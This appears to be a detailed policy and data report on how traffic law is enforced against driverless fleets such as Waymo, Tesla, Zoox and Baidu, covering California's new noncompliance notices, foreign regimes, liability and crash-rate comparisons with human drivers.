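A strict ranking of rules works poorly when a fallen tree blocks the lane. If keeping to the lane always outranks making progress, the car waits until someone removes the tree. If progress ranks higher, the car may cross a solid line to pass every slow cyclist. Weighted costs have an advantage here because they change with time, so a longer wait gives the car more reason to cross the line once no one is coming the other way. Engineers could also write an exception for a blocked lane, which works well for a tree but is harder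 to apply to a stopped van, whose driver may return in a minute.

A car that stops at a green light because an officer signals "stop" obeys both, since a green light permits a car to go but doesn't require it to. An officer waving cars through a red light does conflict with the light, and the law settles that conflict in the officer's favor. The hard part is perceiving the officer's signal and remembering it. Maierhofer and colleagues leave police signals out of their rules.

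In May 2026 a Waymo car crashed after it lost sight of an officer who had signaled it to stop. Temporal logic can keep such an order in force with the operator $S$, "since". If $h$ means that the officer signals "stop" and $g$ that the officer signals "go", the order remains in force while

$$\neg g \; S \; h$$

is true, meaning that the officer has signaled "stop" and has not signaled "go" since. But then a car would wait forever if the officer simply left. Engineers would need another exception for that, and a car whose view is blocked can't easily tell an officer who has left from one it can't see.

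### Checking the whole fleet

A monitor in each car can warn the planner within milliseconds, but one car rarely breaks a given rule often enough to reveal a pattern. The school-bus fault led to one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a car driving 1,000 miles a week would go more than 20 years between citations.

Fleet-level software can add up violations across thousands of cars and compare versions of the driving software. If many cars break the same rule at one junction, the map there may be wrong. Because the fleet-level software works after the drive, it can also use evidence the car lacked, such as another car's report of a lane closure, a police notice or footage from a school bus. When engineers correct a formula, they can rerun it on old recordings.

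These benefits depend on independent evidence, because adding up thousands of records won't reveal a hazard that the ADS missed in all of them.

Waymo's school-bus recall provides some public evidence that the company watches for violations across its fleet. Waymo's engineers found the fault by investigating a rising rate of illegal passings, so the company must have been counting them. Waymo didn't say in its report to NHTSA whether software checked each drive against a written rule or people reviewed selected recordings. It also didn't give the rates, so outsiders can't compare its count with the violations that school-bus cameras recorded.

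## How traffic law is enforced against a fleet operator

A company can keep its own count of its cars' traffic violations private. Police officers can record violations independently, but traffic tickets are designed for cars with drivers. According to Rodriguez's *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026), officers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in front of them in September 2025 but had nobody to ticket.

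An officer can leave a parking ticket on a driverless car, and its registered owner has to pay. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, totaling $957,008 in fines, according to Herger's *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (2026). But running a red light is normally an offense by whoever was driving.

### Who could answer for the driving

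Lawmakers have to make somebody else answer for a moving violation. The table lists the main candidates.

| Candidate | Reason to choose them | What they may not control |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the ADS | Can correct the driving software in every car | Routes and staffing, if another company runs the fleet |
| Fleet operator | Decides where and when the cars drive and who supports them | The driving software, if it bought the cars |
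| Remote worker | May have given the advice or command that led to the violation | Most of the driving |
| Vehicle owner | Easy to find through the registration | Almost everything, if the owner is a leasing company |

The choice makes little practical difference for Waymo, which builds the ADS, runs the service and owns the cars. It would matter for Baidu's cars in Dubai, which another company operates.

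California enforces traffic law against a driverless car's manufacturer. State law counts a company that adds self-driving technology to another company's car as the manufacturer, so Waymo is responsible for its Jaguars.

### From the officer to the DMV

Assembly Bill 1777, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2024, created the notice of noncompliance. Officers have been able to issue these notices since July 1, 2026. The steps below come from the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* and its memo to the companies, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

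1. An officer sees an apparent violation of the state's Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance.
2. If the officer stops the car, they may tell the company's remote staff that a notice is coming. The staff must follow the officer's instructions and can't move the car until the officer directs them to.
3. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance documents, or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene.
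4. The company files the notice with the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous.
5. The DMV decides whether to ask for more information and whether to act.

An officer who doesn't stop the car sends the notice to the company and the DMV within 72 hours. After a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to forward the notice, and California State Assembly staff pointed out that police have no clear way to check whether the DMV received it. A company that fails to forward a notice can lose its permit, but only if the DMV learns the notice exists. Having officers send the DMV a copy in every case would solve this with little extra work.

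The deadline is slightly unclear. The statute requires the company to file within 72 hours "of issuance", as Public.law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* reproduces it, while the DMV's regulation counts from when the company receives the notice. A notice left with a car's documents could stay in the car for some time before an employee picks it up.

The notice must confirm that the automated technology was on. That could be hard to do if a remote driver was steering when the violation happened. The rules require an indicator in the cabin, but it might not show whether the ADS or a remote driver is in control. Tesla's crash reports marked the ADS as engaged in all five crashes under remote control.

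A driver who gets a ticket can contest it in court, where a judge decides whether the violation happened. The rules on notices include no such step, and the company's filing is not a plea, so the violation remains an allegation. The company can't clear its record of a mistaken notice, and the officer can't get a ruling that the car broke the law.

The DMV can follow up by demanding sensor data, the car's braking and steering commands, and video of the whole stop. It can also require the company to identify all similar incidents and explain what it did about them. This second demand is probably the most useful, because an officer may have seen only one of several illegal U-turns. The company normally has a "reasonable time" to answer. The DMV can set a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard, and the regulation lists running a red light as an example that may justify one.

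The regulations don't require the DMV to publish how many notices it receives or what it does with them, so finding out what officers have issued since July may take a public-records request. According to CBS News, the DMV cited two recent incidents when it barred Waymo from freeways in November: the construction closure near Burlingame and the traffic break on Interstate 280. It's not clear whether a notice played any part in the decision.

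### What the DMV can do next

The DMV rarely used its old power to suspend or revoke permits. The California State Assembly paper lists two companies the DMV had acted against, Pony.ai and Cruise. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire truck, the DMV had no power to order a cut in the company's fleet, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% reduction.

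It can now choose from a wider range of measures.

| Measure | Grounds | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Any reported incident, including a notice | The company must make a good-faith effort to answer |
| Restriction, suspension or revocation after 30 days | Includes misleading information, ignored demands, unreasonable risk | The company can get a hearing before the measure takes effect |
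| Immediate restriction, suspension or revocation | Includes an imminent hazard, misrepresented safety information, an open federal recall of the ADS | The company can get a hearing within 21 days of asking, but the measure stays in force |

A restriction can reduce the number of cars in an area, limit which roads they use or the hours and weather in which they drive, or require a person on board. The DMV's April announcement also lists limits on speed. The DMV must lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has corrected the problem. The hearing officer comes from the DMV, so a company that thinks the DMV has misjudged the risk must first persuade the DMV.

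A traffic violation alone isn't a listed ground for suspension. The DMV would have to argue that one or more violations showed an unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard, and as Covington notes, the regulations don't define "unreasonable risk". One version of the unreasonable-risk ground, in the rules for commercial service, mentions only the risk from "testing". This looks like a drafting mistake, but a company fighting a suspension would presumably bring it up.

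The companies also have a defense in their permits. They certify that the ADS is designed to obey traffic law except when breaking it is "necessary to enhance the safety" of passengers or other people. The permit therefore allows a car to cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist, but the company has a weaker excuse if the car crosses one to get around a slow van.

The regulation's ground for suspension based on federal recalls is broad. The November recall over closed freeway lanes covers Waymo's entire fleet, so under the text of the regulation the DMV could apparently suspend every Waymo car in California, including those that never leave city streets. Limiting the order to freeways fit the hazard better.

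Using the broader power might also do harm by giving companies a reason to delay recalls. They decide when to file most recalls, and they could lose their permits for filing one. The DMV can reduce that risk by suspending cars only when the defect is dangerous and the company hasn't already kept them away from the danger.

### Emergency calls and exclusion zones

Some of California's new duties apply before anyone breaks a traffic law. Whenever its cars are on the road, a company must staff a dedicated phone line and answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials near a car must be able to reach someone just as quickly through a two-way voice device. Whoever answers must know what is happening around the car. The company must also have staff who can immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

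On the night of the San Francisco blackout, one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line with Waymo, so the new standard for answering calls would be a large improvement if companies met it. It doesn't limit how long a car may stay in the way after the company answers, and companies don't have to report their answering times. A city's call logs may be the best evidence of whether they comply.

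Local emergency officials can also declare an exclusion zone by sending the company an electronic message. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The two-minute limit applies only to sending that instruction, although Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) describes it as a deadline for clearing the area. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency changed its definition to match the statute after commenters objected that the draft went further.

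The difference matters most in a traffic jam, where a company could send the instruction on time and its cars still couldn't get out. The California DMV announcement is stricter. Under it, cars inside must exit, and violations may lead to restrictions or suspension, "depending on the circumstances". That wording would allow the DMV to excuse a trapped car, but companies can't tell what other circumstances it would excuse.

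A city has to arrange to send such messages in advance, because the company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to provide the necessary information after an official asks for it. A message would have helped at the Grant Avenue fire only if San Francisco's officials had already set up the connection.

### Standards for remote staff

California's standards for remote workers depend on whether they drive the car or advise it. The table summarizes the requirements in the California DMV's testing regulations, which also apply to commercial service.

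| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's license | Valid for at least three years | Valid |
| State permit | Yes | No |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drunk-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Certified for each kind of task | Certified for each kind of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe how it reduces it | No requirement |
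| Police instructions | Must obey | Must obey |

The DMV aligned its definitions of the two jobs with SAE's after the industry complained that the draft didn't match. As a result, someone who tells a car that a light is green falls under the lighter standard, even though the answer can send the car into an intersection, just as pressing the accelerator would.

Even under the heavier standard, a clean driving record doesn't show that someone can read a video feed accurately. Testing people on recorded scenes and publishing the error rate would address this more directly.

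The California DMV accepts foreign licenses, so Waymo can keep its remote assistants in the Philippines. The DMV doesn't set a minimum ratio of assistants to cars, but a company must explain how it decides how many to have available. According to the California State Assembly paper, remote drivers of ordinary cars have no legal limit on their hours, whereas California taxi drivers can't drive more than 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break.

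### Citations in Texas

Since 2017, Texas law has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator for the purposes of traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car, so police can cite the company. Since May 2026, companies have also needed state authorization to run driverless commercial services. The Texas DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke that authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

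The Austin school bus cases are a rare test of what citations do. Waymo linked 12 citations there to its software fault. Those citations alone didn't stop its vehicles from passing the buses, but they gave the company dated, independent records of a repeated mistake, and it listed them in its report to NHTSA.

The citations probably mattered more for the information they gave the company than for the fines, although the school district's complaints and NHTSA's investigation make it hard to be sure. A notice in California could give the same kind of information without a fine, as long as it reaches the company's engineers as well as its lawyers.

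### Federal recalls

NHTSA doesn't enforce traffic law, but it can order a recall when a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and it can penalize a manufacturer that reports a defect late. Traditionally, the states regulated drivers and the federal government regulated vehicles. But in a driverless car the driving system is part of the vehicle, so dangerous driving can be a defect.

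A human driver who moved off after an officer signaled them to stop might get a ticket. In Waymo's November recall over police hand signals, the same mistake counted as a defect in the whole fleet, because the next car in that situation would probably have made it too.

A recall covers more cars than a notice but applies to fewer kinds of misconduct. An illegal U-turn on an empty street breaks the law without creating much risk, so NHTSA would have little reason to treat it as a defect. If a remote assistant gives a car a wrong answer, the problem may be in the assistant's training or display, so a vehicle recall is less clearly the right remedy. The state can address both kinds of problem through the company's permit.

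The law firm Covington suggests that California's requirements for a voice device and a cabin indicator could intrude on NHTSA's authority over vehicle design, in which case federal law might override them. It expects further challenges to the state's regulations, including from the Teamsters union, which has threatened to sue. The union's dispute with the DMV is mostly over driverless trucks, but a court could also examine other parts of the rules.

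### Germany's technical supervisor

Under a 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act, a driverless vehicle in an approved area must have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle and authorize maneuvers remotely. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, must make sure that someone performs this role. The supervisor must assess maneuvers that the vehicle proposes when it can't continue, respond to signals about its condition, and contact passengers if it stops in a minimal risk condition. The implementing rules require the supervisor to have technical qualifications.

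The technical supervisor does less supervising than the title suggests. The law doesn't require them to watch a vehicle continuously, so one person can be responsible for several. In Koopman's terms, the technical supervisor is mostly a decider and a responder, and would probably have missed the cars in California that drove into closed lanes without signalling a problem.

The German law adds a personal duty to act on the vehicle's signals. Shi and colleagues describe "remote intervention" as a category between advice and driving, where a person overrides the ADS by ordering a safe stop or switching it off. California requires remote assistants to have a similar ability to immobilize a car, but its rules mainly call for using it when a first responder instructs them to.

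Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect on December 1, 2025, and allows it in approved areas for a five-year trial period. The ordinance treats the remote driver as the driver, so traffic law applies to that person much as it would to someone behind the wheel. This approach works because one person is driving, so it wouldn't work for a technical supervisor who approved a maneuver that the vehicle then carried out badly.

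### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two roles, which the same company can hold. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the developer or manufacturer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle can travel without a responsible person on board, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Regulators can order either one to correct a problem, fine it, or suspend its authorization or license.

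Much of the act still depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, and planned to permit pilots of taxi-like services from spring 2026. Baidu's London tests in July 2026 had safety operators on board, so they didn't test how the division of responsibility works in practice.

China has regulated staffing more directly. National guidelines issued in 2023 set a ratio of one remote safety operator to three vehicles, which has since been loosened. Who bears a traffic penalty can vary by city. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation holds the owner or manager of a driverless car responsible for its traffic violations. If a defect caused a crash, the owner or manager may later recover compensation for it from the manufacturer.

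A staffing ratio is easy to inspect, but it doesn't measure how often a company's cars break traffic law. A company with one operator per three cars could break the law more often than one with far fewer operators per car. The halt to new permits after the Wuhan failure put pressure on companies rather than individual operators.

### Does a notice without a fine deter?

A California notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and, after enough violations, loses their license. San Bruno police sergeant Scott Smithmatungol welcomed the notices because he wants companies held accountable like human drivers, and he told Rodriguez he wished the rule had existed when testing began. The notices don't hold companies accountable to quite the same degree, and according to the California State Assembly paper, it was unclear what action, if any, the DMV would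 take on them.

The DMV says the notices are meant to increase "visibility and accountability". Waymo said it was reviewing the new rules and appreciated the chance to help inform them. The industry's trade association praised the wider framework as a clear path to testing and deployment, according to Speedway Media. Companies can plausibly argue that they already have strong reasons to correct violations, because a crash or a lost permit would cost them far more than a ticket.

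Koopman told Rodriguez that "even a several-hundred-dollar ticket fine doesn't mean much to a big company." He sees some merit in the argument that keeping score is enough, but thinks the real question is how the score is used. The Truth About Cars' *California to Start Ticketing Driverless Cars* makes a similar point about fines, noting that Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, is worth nearly $4 trillion.

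San Francisco's parking tickets do carry fines, so they are useful evidence of whether fines work. Waymo received 4,178 tickets in 2025, or about 11 a day, and 4,131 from January 1 to July 17, 2026, or about 21 a day. Judging by the number of cars in its recalls, its national fleet was perhaps two-thirds larger in the first half of 2026 than on average in 2025, while daily tickets rose by more than 80%. The San Francisco fleet may have grown at a different rate, but these figures provide no evidence that fines made each car park more lawfully.

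The fines averaged about $115 each and totaled about $12,000 a week. A company may decide that stopping illegally is worth that price if it saves passengers a walk and keeps the cars moving. A notice without a fine can't become a routine business expense in the same way. Parking is a weak guide to moving violations, though, because a car that runs a red light can kill someone, and a company has reasons besides fines to prevent that.

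A permit restriction can cost an operator much more than a fine. If a freeway ban lost Waymo 2% of its half a million weekly rides, and each would have earned $20, the company would lose $200,000 a week, as much as 400 fines of $500. (The 2% and the $20 are invented for illustration.) The ban would also delay the company's growth, which its investors may care about more than the lost fares.

A large penalty deters only if the company expects the regulator to use it. The DMV seldom used its old power to revoke a permit because it was so drastic, and a company could reasonably assume that a few illegal turns wouldn't trigger it. The November freeway order makes the threat more believable, because the DMV issued it within seven months of gaining the power to impose restrictions. But the order concerned cars entering active construction zones, and nobody yet knows whether the DMV would restrict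 a company over a long run of minor violations.

That suggests notices will probably deter repeated and dangerous violations better than scattered minor ones. A fixed threshold for review could help with the minor ones, but the threshold used for human drivers wouldn't work for a fleet. California can suspend a driver who collects four points in 12 months, and most moving violations count for one. A fleet could reach four in an afternoon because it drives so much. Adjusting for distance would make the limit far too lenient. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, four points is about 333 per million miles, so a fleet driving a million miles a week could receive 333 one-point notices every week and stay just within the limit.

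A better threshold would compare the fleet's notices per million miles with the rate at which ordinary drivers get tickets on the same streets. Even this comparison could mislead, because officers may stop driverless cars more or less readily than others. The DMV already collects the fleet's mileage, and publishing the number of notices beside it would let cities and competitors see whether the rate is rising. A company that advertises its safety record might care more about that than about paying a few hundred dollars per violation.

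Fines would still have an advantage over notices if the law let a company contest them, because someone independent would have to decide whether the car broke the law. Fines would also penalize every proven violation without waiting for the DMV to act. This matters particularly to a city such as San Francisco, whose residents and fire crews deal with the blocked streets while a state agency decides whether to respond. A modest fine on top of the DMV's powers seems better than either alone, provided that nobody treats payment as settling the matter.

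### Who should be liable

Holding the manufacturer responsible for traffic violations has a practical advantage because the manufacturer can change how every car drives. A penalty on a remote assistant corrects one person's behavior at most, and Koopman warns that it could make the employee a scapegoat for a bad design.

In March 2018, an Uber vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death caused by an automated test car. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had failed at her job, but Uber had designed a system that depended on one person staying alert through long stretches of uneventful driving.

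Remote workers still shouldn't be immune. No software update would correct the behavior of someone who steers a car remotely while drunk or knowingly directs it through a crosswalk full of people. Germany's rule for remote drivers handles drunk driving well. But when an assistant makes an honest mistake after having only seconds to interpret a blurry image, the company is better placed to prevent the next one, because it chose the image, the time limit and the training.

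Deciding whom to cite is harder when the manufacturer and the fleet operator are different companies. Suppose a manufacturer sells cars to a taxi company, which hires too few remote assistants, and a car blocks a fire engine for 20 minutes while it waits for help. Under California's approach, the manufacturer gets the notice for any traffic violation, even though the taxi company caused the delay. The manufacturer could use its contract to demand better staffing, but it might hesitate to press a large customer.

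Britain's division handles that case better because the regulator can act against the operator directly. The division is harder to apply when an assistant makes a mistake and the ADS accepts it, as in the Austin school-bus case. If the law made the companies split the blame, each would have a reason to focus on proving the other at fault. Regulators can avoid this by requiring each company to correct its own part before fault is settled, so that the operator retrains its assistants and the developer makes the ADS check their answers.

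## How often driverless fleets crash compared with human drivers

Police notices are too new to show how safely the fleets drive. Federal crash reports go back to 2021, and Waymo's now cover enough driving to compare its fleet with human drivers.

The comparison needs crash and mileage totals for both the fleet and the human benchmark. Researchers have to make choices about all four numbers, and some of those choices change the result a great deal.

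### Choosing what to count

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it files under NHTSA's Standing General Order. It counts every crash in which a driverless Waymo in traffic hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which the Waymo was legally parked or nothing touched it, because police records of human crashes leave those out too.

Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone in the chain of collisions. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a crash in Los Angeles in July 2026 in which a car seriously injured a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. If the police report confirms the injury, the crash should count as a serious one for Waymo, even though the robotaxi never touched the pedestrian.

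Waymo used to compare its rate of minor scrapes with that of human drivers as well. It dropped that comparison after the federal reporting rules changed in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). The rules now require reports of some low-damage crashes but not others, and no human data have the same gaps. Little was lost, because people report scrapes so inconsistently that this was always the weakest benchmark.

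Crash rates also depend on whether researchers count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's rate counts its own vehicles, so 3.3 is the right comparison. If researchers used 1.9 instead, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would appear to crash over 70% more often.

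### Matching roads and correcting for unreported crashes

Waymo's benchmark uses police records and mileage estimates from the counties where its cars drive, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then adjusts for where in each county the cars go, using a method that *Dynamic Benchmarks* introduced. If $w_a$ is the share of the fleet's miles in area $a$ and $h_a$ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

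$$\sum_a w_a h_a.$$

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. A fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown would be compared with a benchmark of 5, the rate human drivers would average with that same mix of driving.

Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. The comparison may therefore understate its advantage, since people crash more often per mile late at night and robotaxis probably do a larger share of their driving then than people do.

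The last correction is for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. This national estimate may not fit every city, but even without the correction, Waymo's cars had 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. For airbag deployments and serious injuries, Waymo uses the police figures unchanged.

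### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. About 92 million of those were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

Waymo publishes percentages and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the crash counts. The intervals in the table come from treating those counts as Poisson-distributed and the benchmark as exact.

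| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

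These intervals cover only chance. They would not reveal a benchmark that was too high.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169.

In most Waymo crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag, another driver seems to have run into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 such crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 in which the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Odd braking could invite such crashes, but if Waymo's cars often braked oddly, one would expect their rate to be more than half that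 of human drivers.

### Peer-reviewed papers and insurance claims

Waymo's researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than with human drivers. A 2025 paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections. Reviewers can check whether the method is sound, but they don't audit the mileage.

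Insurance claims offer a different kind of evidence. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers from similar areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Compared with | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer bodily-injury claims |
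|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | 88% | 92% |
| Newer vehicles with modern driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

People can file a liability claim without calling the police, and someone whose car a Waymo damaged has a financial reason to file one. Liability claims are also some evidence of fault, since people usually claim against the party they blame. The study still relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and it covers less than a tenth of the distance the fleet has now driven.

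### What researchers outside Waymo found

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that auto insurers fund. The three researchers read the written account of each crash in the federal data from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of them had to agree. They counted the 159 of 736 crashes that they rated "yes" or "maybe".

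This avoids estimating how many crashes human drivers hide, but relies on the researchers' own judgment instead. As a check on that judgment, police appear in the federal records for 68% of the crashes the researchers marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of the rest.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

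The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found a crash rate 35% below that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The gap narrows when only injury crashes are compared, because the IIHS reduction is then about 76%. The remaining gap comes mainly from the human benchmarks. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.27.

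Correcting IIHS's San Francisco figure for unreported crashes raises it to 1.87, still less than a third of Waymo's. The same correction makes the two benchmarks agree almost exactly in Phoenix (1.96 and 1.95) and closely in Los Angeles (2.54 and 2.49), so the gap in San Francisco probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's weighting seems to give a fairer comparison, but it makes the result depend heavily on one adjustment.

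In the four cities covered by both the IIHS benchmarks and Waymo's latest crash data, human drivers would have had about 549 injury crashes over the distance Waymo drove, after correcting for unreported crashes. Waymo had about 176, or 68% fewer. Omitting the correction favors human drivers, but Waymo still had 53% fewer injury crashes.

### Empty cars and fewer injuries

A human-driven car always has someone in it, but robotaxis often drive empty between trips. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo was empty. With fewer people inside, robotaxi crashes can injure fewer people even if the cars drive no better than humans do.

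Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured how much empty cars affect the severity of driverless crashes. He used a language model to sort the federal crash reports from every company into the crash types in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Among driverless crashes that caused at least a moderate injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. The share rose to 44% when he counted only occupied driverless cars, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference.

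Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer because it suggests that most of the reduction comes from having fewer hard collisions. Injuries avoided because a car was empty are also a benefit, although Teoh and colleagues point out that empty trips could offset some of it by adding traffic.

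### Can a company be trusted with its own numbers?

Waymo publishes the identifying number of each crash it counts, so anyone can check its totals against the federal reports. But Waymo writes those reports, and only Waymo measures the miles its vehicles drive. Although the IIHS researchers are independent of Waymo, their study relies on its reports and mileage figures.

Jang found reason for caution about the crash narratives, which come from several companies. The coded fields for points of contact showed 26 crashes in which the driverless car struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified only 7 of them when it read the narratives alone. The way the companies described the crashes seems to have influenced the model, even though it was instructed to use only contact points.

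A company would take a bigger risk by leaving out a serious crash than by describing one favorably. NHTSA took action against Cruise after it failed to fully report its 2023 pedestrian crash, and police, hospitals and other drivers know about most injury crashes. Mileage is harder for outsiders to check, but California's new quarterly mileage reports go to a regulator that can suspend a company's permit for misleading it.

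### Does an average over changing software mean anything?

Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from Waymo's accumulated miles because the company constantly changes its software and vehicles. Miles driven in Phoenix in 2021, for example, may not show how safely its cars drive today.

Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of its total through June 2026 came in the first half of that year. Its cumulative injury reduction against the human benchmark was 82% at both dates. If the benchmark per mile stayed about the same, the reduction for those six months alone would have been roughly 81% to 83%. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

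The overall record has held up through many software releases, but that doesn't show that each release was safe. The August 2025 software made cars pass stopped school buses, which barely affects injury counts because, luckily, no child was hurt.

### Freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Its published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets because it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles to compare. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides benchmarks for human drivers on freeways.

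Waymo's results from city streets may not carry over to freeways. Much of its advantage comes from intersections and pedestrians, and freeways have few of either. People are also better at freeway driving. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* found that fatal crash rates on surface streets in the 50 largest urban areas were on average 2.3 times as high as on freeways. Waymo's freeway service is suspended, so the company can't collect the driverless miles needed to find out whether its advantage holds there.

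### Drunk and reckless drivers

The human benchmark includes people who drive drunk, tired or while texting, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, since the first shows how people actually drive and the second shows how well they could.

The right human benchmark depends on what the robotaxi replaces. The average driver is a fair standard for judging the effect on a city's roads, because drunk drivers are part of the traffic. For a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human-driven taxi, the fair standard is a sober professional, but Waymo says the public data aren't good enough to build that benchmark across a wide range of crashes.

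As a rough calculation, suppose that removing every drunk, distracted or reckless driver would halve the human injury-crash rate. The expected number of crashes would fall from 1,024 to 512, and Waymo's 183 would still be 64% fewer. The insurance comparison with newer cars also favors Waymo, though it accounts more for differences between cars than between drivers.

### Harm that never becomes a crash

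Crash rates exclude delays and traffic violations that involve no collision, as the San Francisco blackout showed. Waymo replies that the rates do include crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi that has stopped unexpectedly. But they exclude some other crashes that a stopped car causes.

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although that car wasn't approved for freeways. It stopped in the right lane. A Honda SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but it falls outside the company's comparison with human drivers because nothing touched the Waymo.

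Excluding crashes that a robotaxi causes without being hit is fair, because police data also omit human drivers who cause crashes this way. The exclusion would matter more if robotaxis caused such crashes more often than people do, which no one has measured. Adding a few of them to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would barely change the overall result.

### Tesla, Zoox, Baidu and Cruise

Nobody can calculate similar rates for Tesla or Zoox from public data. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage.

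- **Tesla** had filed 43 robotaxi crash reports by Motorhead's count, including the five under remote control. Even a total mileage figure would need dividing into trips with and without a safety monitor. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times, but an investigation doesn't show how often the cars crash.
- **Zoox** had 10 crashes in the IIHS study that people might have reported to the police. None of the 10 appears in the federal data as driverless, so they reveal almost nothing about its current service.
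- **Baidu** runs most of its cars in China, where companies don't file reports under the American order.

Crash rates are also unreliable when a fleet has driven few miles. By the end of 2024, Waymo had driven 555,000 driverless miles in Austin and had two crashes that met the IIHS standard. That is 3% above the human rate, but with so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. By June 2026, the cars had driven 21 million miles there, and Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

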